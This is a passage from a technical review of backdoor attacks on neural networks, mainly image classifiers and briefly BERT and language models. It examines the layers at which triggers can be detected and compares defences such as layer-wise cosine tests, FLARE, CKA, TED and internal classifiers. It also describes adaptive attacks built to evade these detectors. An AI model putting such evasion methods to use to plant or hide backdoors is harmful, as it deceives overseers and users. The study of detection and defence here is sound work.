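Real backdoors can also be concentrated in a few neurons. *UNIT* (2024) picked the 1% of neurons in a network's 12th layer that mattered most for poisoned images, and compared their activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images. In backdoored networks, these neurons were much more active on the poisoned images. In a clean network, with the BadNets patch as a stand-in trigger, the two distributions were indistinguishable. An average over the whole layer might not show a shift in 1% of its neurons.

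### A critical layer in the second half of the network

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) measured the cosine similarity at every layer of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and the more compact MobileNetV2. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes, and used six attacks: a 2×2 square, blended noise, WaNet, ISSBA, input-aware triggers, and a clean-label attack with the same square.

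For each backdoored network, the centroid of the target class at every layer was computed from 10% of the clean test images in that class. Cosine similarity to the centroid was then measured at each layer for the clean and triggered test images that the network assigned to the target class, and averaged separately for the two groups.

The gap between the averages widened with depth up to what Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer, then narrowed. This happened because, in the second half of the network, clean images moved towards their centroid before triggered images did. The critical layer often came earlier than the last layer before the fully connected classifier, which most earlier defences had examined. In MobileNetV2 trained on GTSRB, images with the square already resembled clean ones by that last layer.

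A defender without triggered images can't measure the gap, but Jebreel and colleagues noticed that clean images alone indicate where it will be. Their rule has four steps:

1. For every layer in the second half of the network, average the cosine similarity between clean images of a class and their centroid.
2. Find the layer where this average rises most compared with the layer before. They name it the layer of interest.
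3. For each clean image, add up its cosines at this layer and the two layers before it, and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these sums.
4. Flag a new input that the network assigns to the class if its own sum is below μ − 2.5σ.

Suppose the average cosines for clean images at layers 5 to 10 are 0.60, 0.63, 0.68, 0.75, 0.93 and 0.95. The largest rise, 0.18, comes at layer 9, so the method sums the cosines at layers 7 to 9. This sum averages 2.36 for clean images, and with σ = 0.1 the threshold is 2.11. A triggered image with cosines of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.85 has a sum of 1.70, which is below the threshold, so the method rejects it.

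On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, this method detected an average of 98.09% of triggered inputs across the six attacks, with false alarms on 1.34% of clean inputs. Its lowest detection rate was 91.04%, on WaNet. On GTSRB with MobileNetV2, it detected all triggered inputs but raised false alarms on 5.92% of clean ones. If the sums followed a normal distribution, only 0.6% of clean images would fall below the threshold. The defender had roughly 29 clean images per class on GTSRB and 100 on CIFAR-10, so poorer estimates of μ and σ may explain part of the difference in false alarm rates.

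The choice of layer strongly affected detection of the square trigger on GTSRB. The same cosine test caught 99.99% of triggered inputs at the selected layers and 1.31% at the last feature layer. The detection rate of activation clustering, an older defence that looks for two clusters among the activations of each class, rose from 0.3% to 96.32% when it used the selected layers.

Jebreel and colleagues also ran their detector on single layers of ResNet18, counting each convolutional block as one layer, for ten in total. The table shows the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images it caught. False alarms stayed below 2.3% throughout.

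| Layer | WaNet | Input-aware trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 19.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 34.03 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 6.44 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 30.49 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 61.09 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 78.65 |
| 7 | 68.82 | 88.81 |
| 8 | 98.08 | 99.65 |
| 9 | 59.82 | 99.10 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.36 |

For both triggers, detection was best at layer 8, a relative depth of 0.8.

### What the gap to the target class measures

The triggered images come from other classes, so part of their distance from the target class has nothing to do with the trigger. If the target class is airplanes, for example, the network will place a picture of a ship with a white square in the corner away from the airplanes until the backdoor changes the image's representation. This distance is therefore not enough to conclude that the network recognizes these triggers at around 0.8 of its depth.

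In the four-layer network that sorts cats and dogs, this accounts for the entire gap. At layers 1 to 3, the triggered cat's activations are (1, 0, 1) and the dog centroid is (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. A clean cat, with activations (1, 0, 0), also has a cosine of 0 with the dog centroid, so the square unit contributes nothing. At layer 4, the triggered cat's scores are (1, 5), and its cosine with the dog centroid (0, 1) rises to 0.98. The gap is largest while the network treats the image as a cat and nearly vanishes once the backdoor takes effect.

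Jebreel and colleagues give a similar explanation for the peak. They say triggered images are still far from the target class at that point because the backdoor has not yet activated. Their curves include only images that the network assigned to the target class, so they don't show where clean images from other classes would lie. If clean ships and triggered ships were equally far from the airplane centroid at layer 7, the trigger would not contribute to the gap there.

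The results for WaNet fit this reading well. The detector found nothing at layers 1 to 6, worked at layers 7 to 9, and failed at layer 10, where the activations are the class scores and triggered and clean inputs have the same label. By contrast, it caught 34% of images with the input-aware trigger at layer 2 and 61% at layer 5, where one would expect the network to have separated the classes much less. That trigger is a visible pattern that probably shifted the activations directly.

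The layers just after the peak matter more for a backdoor's depth than the peak itself, because triggered images join the target class there. Methods that rank an input's nearest neighbours at each layer track this change more directly.

The selection rule also can't return an early layer. With ten layers, the layer of interest is always layer 6 or later. Jebreel and colleagues restrict the search to the second half of the layers to save computation and because clean images approach their class there. Their curves over all layers are better evidence for a late peak. The widest gap fell at the layer of interest or one of the two layers before it in every case except WaNet in MobileNetV2 on GTSRB, where the detector still caught every triggered image.

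How well triggered and clean inputs separate also depends on the measure. With the threshold at 2.5 standard deviations, cosine similarity detected 99.12% of inputs with input-aware triggers on CIFAR-10, while Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between activation vectors, detected 53.13%. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the direction of the activations matters more than their size.

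An attacker who controls training can deliberately reduce the difference between triggered and clean inputs. Jebreel and colleagues simulated this by minimizing (1 − β)·L + β·D, where L is the usual training loss and D is the cosine distance between triggered images and the target centroids. At β = 0.9, their detector still caught 94.20% of triggered inputs, whereas activation clustering caught 26.22%. At β = 0.91, their detector caught only 24.20%, and the attack success rate was 96.41%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.33% to 79.97%. A network can thus have a working backdoor even when its triggered inputs barely differ from clean ones at any of the tested layers.

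### Separation when every class is a target

A better test of separation compares groups that contain the same classes. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to this by comparing triggered and clean training images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes in a ResNet-18, so the two groups do not differ simply because one contains only airplanes.

The attacks also differed in how they labeled triggered images. An all-to-one attack gives every triggered image the same target class. An all-to-all attack gives a triggered image of class i the label i + 1, so the network has to recognize both the original class and the trigger and combine them. An untargeted attack gives triggered images random labels.

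For each attack, 2,000 training images were drawn at random, a tenth of them poisoned, and their activations were plotted at shallow, middle and deep layers. The plots use t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges points in a plane so that neighbours stay close together. With all-to-all labels, images with the BadNets patch formed a separate group at layers 6 and 10, and the separation shrank in deeper layers. With WaNet and all-to-all labels, triggered and clean images were barely separable at most layers.

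We would expect this shrinking if the network uses the trigger up to a certain depth and then needs only the new label. A triggered horse image that the network will classify as a ship can end up among the clean ship images. But t-SNE plots don't measure how well two groups separate, and they distort distances between groups that lie far apart.

The same layer number can refer to different depths in different papers. If Hou and colleagues count each convolutional layer, layers 6 and 10 are at relative depths of about 0.33 and 0.56 in an 18-layer network. Jebreel and colleagues count ten layers, so their layer 10 is the output.

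No single layer separated triggered from clean inputs for every attack, so Hou and colleagues built their defence, FLARE, on all the layers. They train a network on the suspect data and extract one number from each feature map, the grid of activations that a single filter produces. To get this number, they take a bell curve with the mean and variance that batch normalization has stored for the map and find its height at each activation. With mean 0 and variance 1, the height is 0.40 at an activation of 0 and 0.0001 at 4 or −4. They keep the smallest height in each map, which is very low if any activation is far above or below the mean.

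The method then joins these numbers across all layers, compresses them, and divides the images into two clusters. Clean images tend to split into their classes in the last layers, which would produce many small clusters, so the method drops layers one by one from the end until the larger cluster holds together over a wide enough range of densities. In one test, skipping this step raised the share of false alarms from 0% to 20.15%. The method treats the final cluster that survives over the wider range of densities as poisoned, since images that share a trigger pack tightly together.

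The table gives the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 training images that each method found, in percent. Activation clustering uses only the last hidden layer.

| Trigger and labels | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 99.54 | 100.00 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 0.04 | 100.00 |
| BadNets, untargeted | 0.66 | 100.00 |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 90.36 | 98.14 |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 0.00 | 95.76 |
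| WaNet, untargeted | 0.30 | 80.52 |

Across 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE did worst against untargeted WaNet, and its false alarm rate never exceeded 0.27%. Against Ada-Patch, FLARE found 92.10% of poisoned images, with a false alarm rate of 1.05%. Ada-Patch adds correctly labelled triggered images to the training data to make poisoned and clean activations overlap.

FLARE's 95.76% on all-to-all WaNet is surprising, given how little the plots show at any layer. Weak signals from many layers can add up. If triggered and clean images differ by half a standard deviation in each of 16 layers, and the layers vary independently, a single layer gives an AUC of 0.64 and all 16 together give 0.92. Real layers are not independent, so the gain is smaller. Another reason may be that FLARE keeps the most extreme activation in each map, which a plot of the whole layer can hide. When Hou and colleagues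 kept only one extreme value per layer instead of one per map, detection of ISSBA fell from 99.98% to 88.32%.

The collapse of activation clustering is weaker evidence that the last layer mixes the two groups. At a 10% poisoning rate, about half of the images labelled with the target class carry the trigger in an all-to-one attack, compared with about a tenth of each class in an all-to-all attack. The smaller share makes triggered images much harder to separate by dividing each class into two clusters, even if they lie just as far from the clean ones.

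Such results also vary between laboratories, and whether a trigger is separable at the last layer can depend on the details of the experiment. On CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger and all-to-one labels, activation clustering found every triggered image in the tests of Jebreel and colleagues, with 30.69% false alarms, but none in those of Hou and colleagues. Jebreel and colleagues applied it to test images, using a network trained on 5% poisoned data, while Hou and colleagues applied it to training data that was 10% poisoned.

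### When the choice of layer hardly matters

The layer made much less difference in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). The defender already knows the target class and has an estimate of the trigger from another tool. The defender pastes this estimate onto clean images of every other class, leaves the target-class images unaltered, and fits a mixture of normal distributions to each class's activations. When the network assigns a new image to the target class, the defender checks which class's mixture makes the image's activations most likely. If it is the mixture for ships, for example, the image is probably a ship with a trigger.

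The experiments tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18: a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a single bright pixel, and a 3×3 white square. They applied the detector to the penultimate layer and each of the last four convolutional layers. The table compares results, in percent, for the shallowest and deepest of these layers when the attack poisoned images from all nine non-target classes.

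| Trigger | Detected, penultimate layer | Detected, fourth convolutional layer from the end | False alarms, penultimate | False alarms, fourth from the end | Original class identified, penultimate | Original class identified, fourth from the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.97 | 99.97 | 0 | 0 | 69.46 | 49.26 |
| Single pixel | 94.54 | 99.76 | 0 | 0.58 | 63.20 | 37.05 |
| White square | 99.92 | 99.97 | 0 | 8.48 | 89.45 | 63.51 |

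Detection stayed almost perfect at every layer. The only notable cost was more false alarms for the white square.

This conflicts with the critical layer less than it first appears to. The estimated trigger gives this defender labelled examples that approximate triggered inputs, so the detector works more like a probe than like a cosine similarity, and a probe can succeed at any layer that keeps the information. The five layers also cover only about the last quarter of the network, so we can't tell whether the trigger would be separable at a relative depth of 0.3.

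At the penultimate layer, just before the network gives triggered images the target label, their activations still revealed the original class in 63% to 89% of cases (last two columns of the table), compared with about 11% for a random guess among nine classes. So triggered images don't merge completely with the target class, even this late in the network. Some of the measured distance between them and the target class at this layer probably comes from what remains of the original image, such as a ship or horse.

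### CKA and what it leaves out

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of activations instead of one input with one centroid. An experimenter runs the same n inputs through two networks, or through two layers, and stores the activations in matrices A_1 and A_2 with one row per input. The matrix AAᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of inputs, and thus records how alike the layer makes them. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, define the measure as

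K = H A Aᵀ H, with H = I − (1/n) 1 1ᵀ,

CKA = tr(K_1 K_2) / √( tr(K_1 K_1) · tr(K_2 K_2) ).

I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and H subtracts the average activations. The trace tr(K_1 K_2) is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two similarity tables, so CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it equals 1 only if one table is a multiple of the other. CKA doesn't change if the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor, so it is suitable for comparing networks whose individual units don't correspond.

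CKA can miss a trigger completely. Suppose the ordinary units vary between photographs in the layer with 100 ordinary units and one trigger unit, and we compare 1,000 clean photographs with the same photographs after adding the trigger. The trigger unit is 0 on every clean photograph and 1 on every triggered one. Because it is constant within each set, subtracting each set's average removes it, and CKA is exactly 1. The same happens whenever a trigger adds one fixed vector to every input's activations, which is the easiest case for a probe.

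Mixing clean and triggered photographs helps only a little. If half of a large set carries the trigger and the ordinary units vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the CKA between the backdoored network and an otherwise identical one without the trigger unit is again 10/√101, or about 0.995.

### Few comparisons of clean and backdoored networks

Published layer-by-layer CKA comparisons between clean and backdoored networks are rare. The clearest is a small table by Wang and colleagues, which reports CKA at four layers of ResNet-18 and of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Their method is designed for a customer who orders the same model from two suppliers. It searches for a trigger that makes the two models behave differently.

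| Network | layer1 | layer2 | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 0.974 | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.872 |
| ResNet-18, backdoored | 0.945 | 0.768 | 0.542 | 0.427 |
| CLIP, clean | 0.891 | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.795 |
| CLIP, backdoored | 0.863 | 0.632 | 0.497 | 0.314 |

The clean rows presumably compare two clean models. Their values fall slightly with depth, so two networks can differ without any backdoor. The additional drop in the backdoored ResNet-18 is 0.03 at layer1, 0.17 at layer2, 0.36 at layer3 and 0.45 at layer4. Wang and colleagues think the trigger distorts the more abstract features of higher layers, and they chose layer4 for their detector.

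The numbers might also reflect how CKA works. Their method computes it on images that all carry a trigger. If the table does the same, CKA subtracts any fixed shift that the trigger causes in an early layer along with the mean, even if a probe could easily detect that shift. CKA would drop only once the backdoored network stops distinguishing triggered cats from triggered ships, which the clean network still does. That happens as the backdoored network moves both toward the target class, so CKA could be low at layer4 even if the network already detects the trigger at layer1.

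The comparison may also be partly circular. The method builds its triggers partly by lowering CKA, so if the table used such triggers, they would exaggerate the drop at the layer where the method lowers it. The table doesn't identify the trigger, and it gives single values with no spread across networks. It supports the claim that the representations of clean and backdoored networks diverge more in later layers, but it can't show at which layer a network first responds to a trigger.

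Other studies have used CKA to compare a network with a modified version of itself. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) made a backdoored network forget by training it on random labels, then retrained it on the ordinary task. They found that the shallow layers of a ResNet-18 kept many of their original features. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) used CKA to find the layers of a language model whose representations shift most in fine-tuning, and freezing these "critical layers" made it harder to implant a backdoor. Jebreel and colleagues use a similar name for different layers, those where triggered images lie furthest from the target class.

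## Where the prediction switches to the attacker's class

A classifier attached to a layer shows which label the network would give if its computation ended there, which can't be read from distances between activations. In the best-known experiment of this kind, such classifiers still gave the correct label for most images containing a small white square until about three quarters of the computation was done, although a probe could probably have detected the square in the raw pixels.

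### Classifiers attached to a frozen network

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call these attachments internal classifiers. Each one shrinks a layer's activations to a grid of at most 4×4 positions per filter and feeds them to a single fully connected layer, which computes one score per class. Kaya and colleagues put six in each network, after the layers closest to the points where it has done 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its arithmetic on an image.

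To study a finished network, they freeze its weights and train only the internal classifiers, for 25 epochs, so the network's own output doesn't change. They also propose training the network and the classifiers together from scratch, which makes the internal classifiers more accurate but changes the inner layers, so the results would describe a different network. They use the frozen version for the backdoor experiment.

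They kept the attached classifiers simple to interfere as little as possible with the measurement. A more powerful classifier could make the switch appear too early, as nonlinear probes can.

### A white square that takes effect late

The backdoored network was a VGG-16 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a small white square in the lower right corner, and the target class was "dog". The network labelled 92% of clean images correctly and 98% of triggered images as dogs. The table shows how often each classifier still labelled triggered images correctly.

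| Classifier | Share of the arithmetic done | Correct on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth internal | about 60% | 87% |
| Fifth internal | about 75% | 76% |
| Sixth internal | about 90% | 38% |
| Network's own output | 100% | 12% |

Before the fourth classifier, the attack had hardly any success.

The 12% at the output is close to the lowest possible value, because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show dogs, and "dog" is the correct label for them with or without the square. The 12% correct and 98% "dog" add up to more than 100%, so the triggered images must have included real dogs. Almost no other images were classified correctly.

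Kaya and colleagues report the share of "dog" answers only for the network's final output. A wrong answer from the fifth classifier could be "cat" or "horse", so the fall in accuracy only approximates the switch to the target class.

The switch also looks later when depth is measured by share of arithmetic than when it is measured by number of layers. VGG-16 does little arithmetic in its last layers, because pooling has already shrunk the picture to 2×2 positions. Counting operations in the standard design for 32×32 images puts the fourth, fifth and sixth classifiers after the 7th, 9th and 10th of its 13 convolutional layers. With the three fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones, the sixth classifier is at a relative depth of 10/16, or 0.63, but 90% of the arithmetic is already done. The steepest fall in accuracy, from 76% to 38%, happens across a single convolutional layer.

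Networks without a backdoor also change some correct predictions into wrong ones in later layers. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of overthinking. On about 4% of CIFAR-10 test images, at least one internal classifier was correct but the final output was wrong. The backdoor produced the same pattern on most triggered images.

### Why a simple patch changes the answer late

One reason is that training penalizes only the final output. The loss on a poisoned picture falls when the last layer's score for "dog" rises, whether or not the picture looks like a dog at layer 5. The network can carry a signal for the square alongside the ordinary features of a ship and combine them with the class scores near the end, as the four-layer network does with its separate square unit.

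*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) similarly describes triggered inputs as containing high-level features of both their true class and the trigger, while clean inputs from the target class contain only features of that class. On this account, the prediction switches at the depth where the trigger's features start to outweigh the others. Some features of the original class remain after that point, since the test-time detector of Li and colleagues could usually still identify that class at the penultimate layer.

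The geometry of convolutional networks probably contributes too. A unit can respond to the square only if the part of the image it depends on includes the corner. For a 3×3 square in the standard VGG-16, 25 of the 256 positions meet this condition after the fourth convolutional layer, 36 of the 64 after the seventh, and all 16 after the eighth. These are upper limits, because pixels at the edge of a unit's range usually influence it only weakly. Until about the eighth layer, much of an internal classifier's input comes from parts of the picture that the square can't have affected. This fits the timing of the switch well, but Kaya and colleagues tested only one trigger on one network. Testing a larger square, or one in the middle of the picture, would show whether the geometry matters as much as these counts suggest.

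### What an internal classifier can miss

Like the attached classifiers in the cat-and-dog example, an internal classifier trained only on clean pictures ignores any unit that responds to the square. The experiment therefore shows the depth at which the prediction changes, but for detection of the square it shows only that this happens by that depth at the latest.

Classifiers trained on poisoned images would predict the attacker's class at much earlier layers. Kaya and colleagues say they used the training set, but they don't say whether it still contained the poisoned images. The attack almost never succeeds before the fourth classifier, which suggests the training images were clean. This isn't conclusive, because a shallow classifier trained on poisoned images might still have failed to distinguish a tiny white square from the bright corners of many ordinary photographs.

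### Early exits

If the correct answer is available at the fourth classifier, the network could stop there. In an early-exit scheme, each internal classifier turns its scores into probabilities, and the first one whose highest probability exceeds a threshold gives the answer. If none exceeds the threshold, the method uses the answer with the highest probability among all the classifiers, including the network's final output.

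With a threshold of 0.8, the backdoored VGG-16 labelled 84% of triggered images correctly, up from 12%, and the share it labelled as dogs fell from 98% to 17%. Some of that 17% must be real dogs. If the network labelled every real dog correctly, the attack succeeded on only about 8% of the other images.

Kaya and colleagues don't give the clean accuracy of the backdoored network at this threshold. For an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, early exits that halved the average amount of arithmetic lowered accuracy only from 93.1% to 92.8%.

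Early exits worked better on triggered images than on the network's ordinary mistakes. Most triggered images exited early with the correct label, so the network evidently processed them much like clean images up to that depth. When a network's prediction for a natural image changes from right to wrong, its confidence in the right answer averages only about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct answers, so these images tend to pass the exits and end up misclassified.

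Engineers mostly use early exits to save computation. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) lists convolutional image classifiers, transformers and large language models among the networks that now have them. Stopping early is one of several remedies that depend on a backdoor's depth, and an attacker who controls training can prepare for it.

*Mind Your Heart* (2022) presents such an attack on networks like those Kaya and colleagues built. During training, the attack pulls the activations of triggered images toward those of the target class at an inner layer, without relying on the internal classifiers. If a defender replaces these classifiers with newly trained ones, the backdoor returns, because the new classifiers learn a region for the target class that also covers the triggered images. The late switch in the VGG-16 therefore results from ordinary poisoning, which does not reward an early switch.

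### Following an input's nearest neighbours

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, follow the same change without attaching classifiers. Their method, TED, needs the network's activations and a small set of clean, labelled reference images, m from each of c classes. It has four steps:

1. Run the new input through the network and note the predicted class.
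2. At each layer l, sort all c × m reference images by the distance between their activations and the input's.
3. Record K_l, the position in this list of the first image from the predicted class.
4. Compare the sequence K_1, K_2, …, K_N with the sequences of clean images, using a standard outlier detector, and flag the input if it is unusual.

Mo and colleagues use ranks because distances in layers of different sizes aren't comparable.

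Suppose there are ten classes with 20 reference images each, and the network classifies a triggered ship as an airplane. If the reference images were ranked in random order, the first airplane would appear at position 9.6 on average (201/21). When they are ranked by distance from the ship in an early layer, the nearest might be ships and other things on blue backgrounds, with the first airplane at position 25, so K_l is 25. Near the output, the nearest image is an airplane and K_l is 1. For a real airplane, K_l might start around 8 and settle at 1 much sooner. The triggered ship does not resemble the predicted class until the backdoor takes effect, and K_l falls to 1 at the depth where that happens.

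The measure can detect a strong response to the square that a classifier trained on clean pictures can miss, because the response also changes the distances. But like other distance measures, it can miss a trigger that affects only a few units.

Mo and colleagues tested TED against a demanding attack they had designed, in which the trigger differs from image to image and works only on images from one class. TED detected every triggered image on three data sets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German road signs) and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the others. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90% when they built the sequence from a random quarter, half or three quarters of the convolutional layers. The difference between triggered images and the others must therefore extend over a good part of the network, since these random samples would often have missed a difference confined to one or two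 layers.

They also tried to hide the detour with a training loss that forced triggered images to match clean images of the target class in the first few layers only. The ranks were still distinctive in the middle layers, and TED caught all triggered images. Two other losses, which reduced the distance between triggered images and the target class, also failed to hide it. These tests used handwritten digits, the easiest of the data sets.

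TED was less precise on a toxic-tweet classifier built on BERT, a language model. The attacker had changed only the trigger word's vector in the embedding table. TED detected about 92% of triggered tweets but wrongly flagged 21% of clean ones.

### When the neighbours mislead

A rank of 1 means that the nearest reference image belongs to the predicted class, however far away that image is. If clean airplanes typically lie at a distance of 2 from one another, a triggered ship classified as an airplane still gets a rank of 1 when it is 10 from the nearest airplane and 10.2 from the nearest ship.

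In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in real networks. They projected the activations of a ResNet-18 backdoored with the Trojan attack into two dimensions at four layers and described four phases. At first, triggered and clean images lie together. The triggered images then drift away from the regions that clean images occupy, but their ranks fluctuate too much to distinguish them from clean images. In the third phase, most triggered images lie outside those regions but already have the lowest possible rank. In the last phase, they rejoin the clean images.

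Two events that TED treats as one thus occur in different phases. The triggered images reach the target class by rank in the third phase but by position only in the fourth. An internal classifier might switch at either point, because its boundaries also divide the empty space far from any clean image. Le and colleagues don't assign layer numbers to the phases, and two-dimensional projections can distort distances, so the evidence supports the order of the phases better than any particular depth.

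TED++, a revision of TED, uses clean images to estimate how thick the region around each class is at every layer. An input that lies farther than this thickness from its nearest neighbour in the predicted class receives the worst possible rank for that layer. The table compares the AUC of the two methods on CIFAR-10, with 5 or 20 clean reference images per class.

| Attack | TED, 5 | TED, 20 | TED++, 5 | TED++, 20 |
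|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.968 | 0.955 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| WaNet | 0.965 | 0.866 | 0.917 | 0.952 |
| Ada-Patch | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Ada-Blend | 0.623 | 0.760 | 0.931 | 0.998 |
| Trojan | 0.629 | 0.791 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Patch that works on one class only | 0.686 | 0.743 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

TED did worse on WaNet with 20 reference images per class than with 5, and worse still with 10 (0.756), so its scores are probably noisy. Differences of less than about 0.1 in its columns probably mean little, but the failures on Ada-Blend, Trojan and the one-class patch are larger than that.

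Ada-Patch and its blended counterpart Ada-Blend are adaptive attacks, designed to make triggered and clean activations overlap. *TED-LaST* (2025) found that under adaptive attacks the ranks of triggered images overlap with those of clean images in most layers. Weighting the layers differently restored the separation, mainly in the later layers. Under non-adaptive attacks, the ranks of triggered images changed more across the layers than those of clean images from the target class. The paper doesn't identify a layer at which triggered images switch to the attacker's class.

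Le and colleagues reach a more confident conclusion about the same family of attacks, that triggered and clean images remain clearly separable in most layers. The two findings are compatible if the attacks disturb the order of the neighbours more than the distance to them. A defender who tracks only the neighbours' ranks would then place the switch too early, or find no switch at all, in a network that still processes triggered images differently from clean ones.

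Other backdoors may be harder to trace through the layers. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that plants a backdoor while compressing a clean network, by choosing whether to round each weight up or down. The backdoored network differs only slightly from the clean one, and TED performed poorly against the attack in most settings. The test was independent of TED's developers, but the researchers who ran it had an interest in showing that their attack evades detection.

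## Which layers' weights hold the backdoor in image classifiers

Researchers can use internal classifiers and nearest neighbours to follow a triggered image through a trained network, or they can alter the network's activations, as Karayalçin and colleagues did by adding directions in vision transformers. None of these methods shows which weights the poisoned training changed. An early layer can carry a clear signal for the trigger even if poisoning never changed its weights, because the backdoor may only need a later layer to start using that signal.

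### The layer that carries the signal and the layer that changed

Poisoned training could have produced the four-layer cat-and-dog network in two ways. The clean network may already have had the square unit in layer 1, left over from an earlier task, with layers 2 and 3 copying it and layer 4 giving it a weight of 0. Poisoned training then only had to raise that weight to 5. Or the clean network may have had no working square unit, so poisoned training had to build the detector in layer 1, the copies in layers 2 and 3, and the weight of 5 in layer 4.

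The two finished networks are identical, so a probe, a distance measure or an attached classifier gives the same depth for both. But poisoning changed one layer in the first case and four in the second. To tell which layers' weights hold the backdoor, we therefore need both the finished network and the clean network it came from.

The ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet classifiers of Abad and colleagues resemble the first case, since their convolutional filters were trained on ordinary photographs and then frozen. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the BadNets patch reached an ASR of up to 99%, compared with 90% for the invisible noise of SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. Frozen filters probably respond strongly to the edges of a bright square and only weakly to a slight warp, so the last layer receives a weaker signal from the warp. But Abad and colleagues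 did not train the same networks from scratch for comparison, and subtle triggers may need more poisoned images whether or not the filters are frozen.

These networks also kept trainable batch-normalization layers, which multiply each filter's output by a trained factor and add a trained offset. Poisoned training could therefore amplify the output of a filter that happened to respond to the square, at any depth, without changing the filter itself.

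### Unfreezing AlexNet layer by layer

Abad and colleagues came closer to testing the last layer alone when they used AlexNet, an older image classifier without batch normalization. It has five convolutional layers, which they call the feature extractor, and three fully connected layers, which form the classifier module. When they trained only the last layer, as they had in the other networks, the attack success rate was nearly 0%.

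They then unfroze the network step by step from the output towards the input, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using a square in the lower right corner as the trigger. They report that the network began to learn the backdoor once the whole classifier module was trainable. That would put the necessary change at the sixth of eight layers, a relative depth of 0.75.

Their description of the plots points to a different layer. They say ASR surges after "the 7th parameter", counting a layer's weights and its offsets as separate parameters. In the standard version of AlexNet, the 7th of 16 such parameters belongs to the fourth convolutional layer, at a relative depth of 0.5, and the classifier module starts at the 11th. So the experiment shows that retraining the last layer was not enough, but it leaves open whether retraining the fully connected layers was.

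Most attacks on AlexNet failed even when the whole classifier module was trainable. On the digits, the ASR stayed around 10% when the trigger square was 4% or 6% of the image's width, and reached up to 80% only when it was 8%. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Abad and colleagues also had to unfreeze part of the feature extractor, and clean accuracy fell from about 46% to about 22%.

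They suspect, but aren't sure, that AlexNet resists because it is small and because of where it applies dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. AlexNet applies dropout to the output of the last convolutional layer, whereas VGG applies it only after the fully connected layers. AlexNet's lack of batch normalization is another possible reason, since batch normalization gave the other three networks trainable parameters at every depth.

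Freezing experiments show which layers have to be trainable for a backdoor to take hold, but the backdoor may end up in different layers when all of them are trainable. Freezing can also block learning in general. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* froze "critical layers" to keep a backdoor out of a language model, but training only those layers on harmless material also gave a lower test loss than training only the others. These layers may simply learn any material quickly.

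### Layer substitution

To find out where a backdoor settled when the whole network was free to change, experimenters can exchange layers between a clean network and a backdoored one. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, turned this into a procedure with three steps:

1. Train a network on clean data until it converges. Then continue training a copy of it on poisoned data until the copy has learned the backdoor.
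2. Put one clean layer l into the backdoored network, measure the fall in ASR, put the backdoored layer back, and repeat this for every layer. The fall is Δ(l) = ASR(backdoored network) − ASR(backdoored network with clean layer l).
3. Rank the layers by Δ. Then go in the reverse direction, copying backdoored layers into the clean network in that order, until its ASR reaches a share τ of the backdoored network's. Zhuang and colleagues normally set τ to 0.95.

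They call the layers copied in step 3 backdoor-critical. Suppose the backdoored network has an ASR of 98%, and replacing only layer A with its clean version lowers this to 12%, replacing only B lowers it to 40%, and replacing only C lowers it to 96%. The order is then A, B, C, and the target is 0.95 × 98% = 93.1%. If the clean network reaches an ASR of 30% with the backdoored layer A and 94% with both A and B, the procedure stops because 94% is above the target, and A and B are the critical layers.

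In the cat-and-dog network, the procedure picks out only layer 4 if the clean version already had a unit that detects the square. If it did not, replacing any one backdoored layer with its clean version stops the trigger from working, and the clean network responds to the trigger only when it has all four backdoored layers.

The two networks must start from the same weights, because networks trained from different starting weights can store the same features in a different order. Unit 7 might respond to fur in one and to wheels in the other. A layer moved between them would receive inputs that don't match its weights, and the ASR would fall whichever layers held the backdoor. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious network usually has no clean version to compare it with, so this method is mostly useful to researchers who plant the backdoor themselves.

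### What the critical layers were

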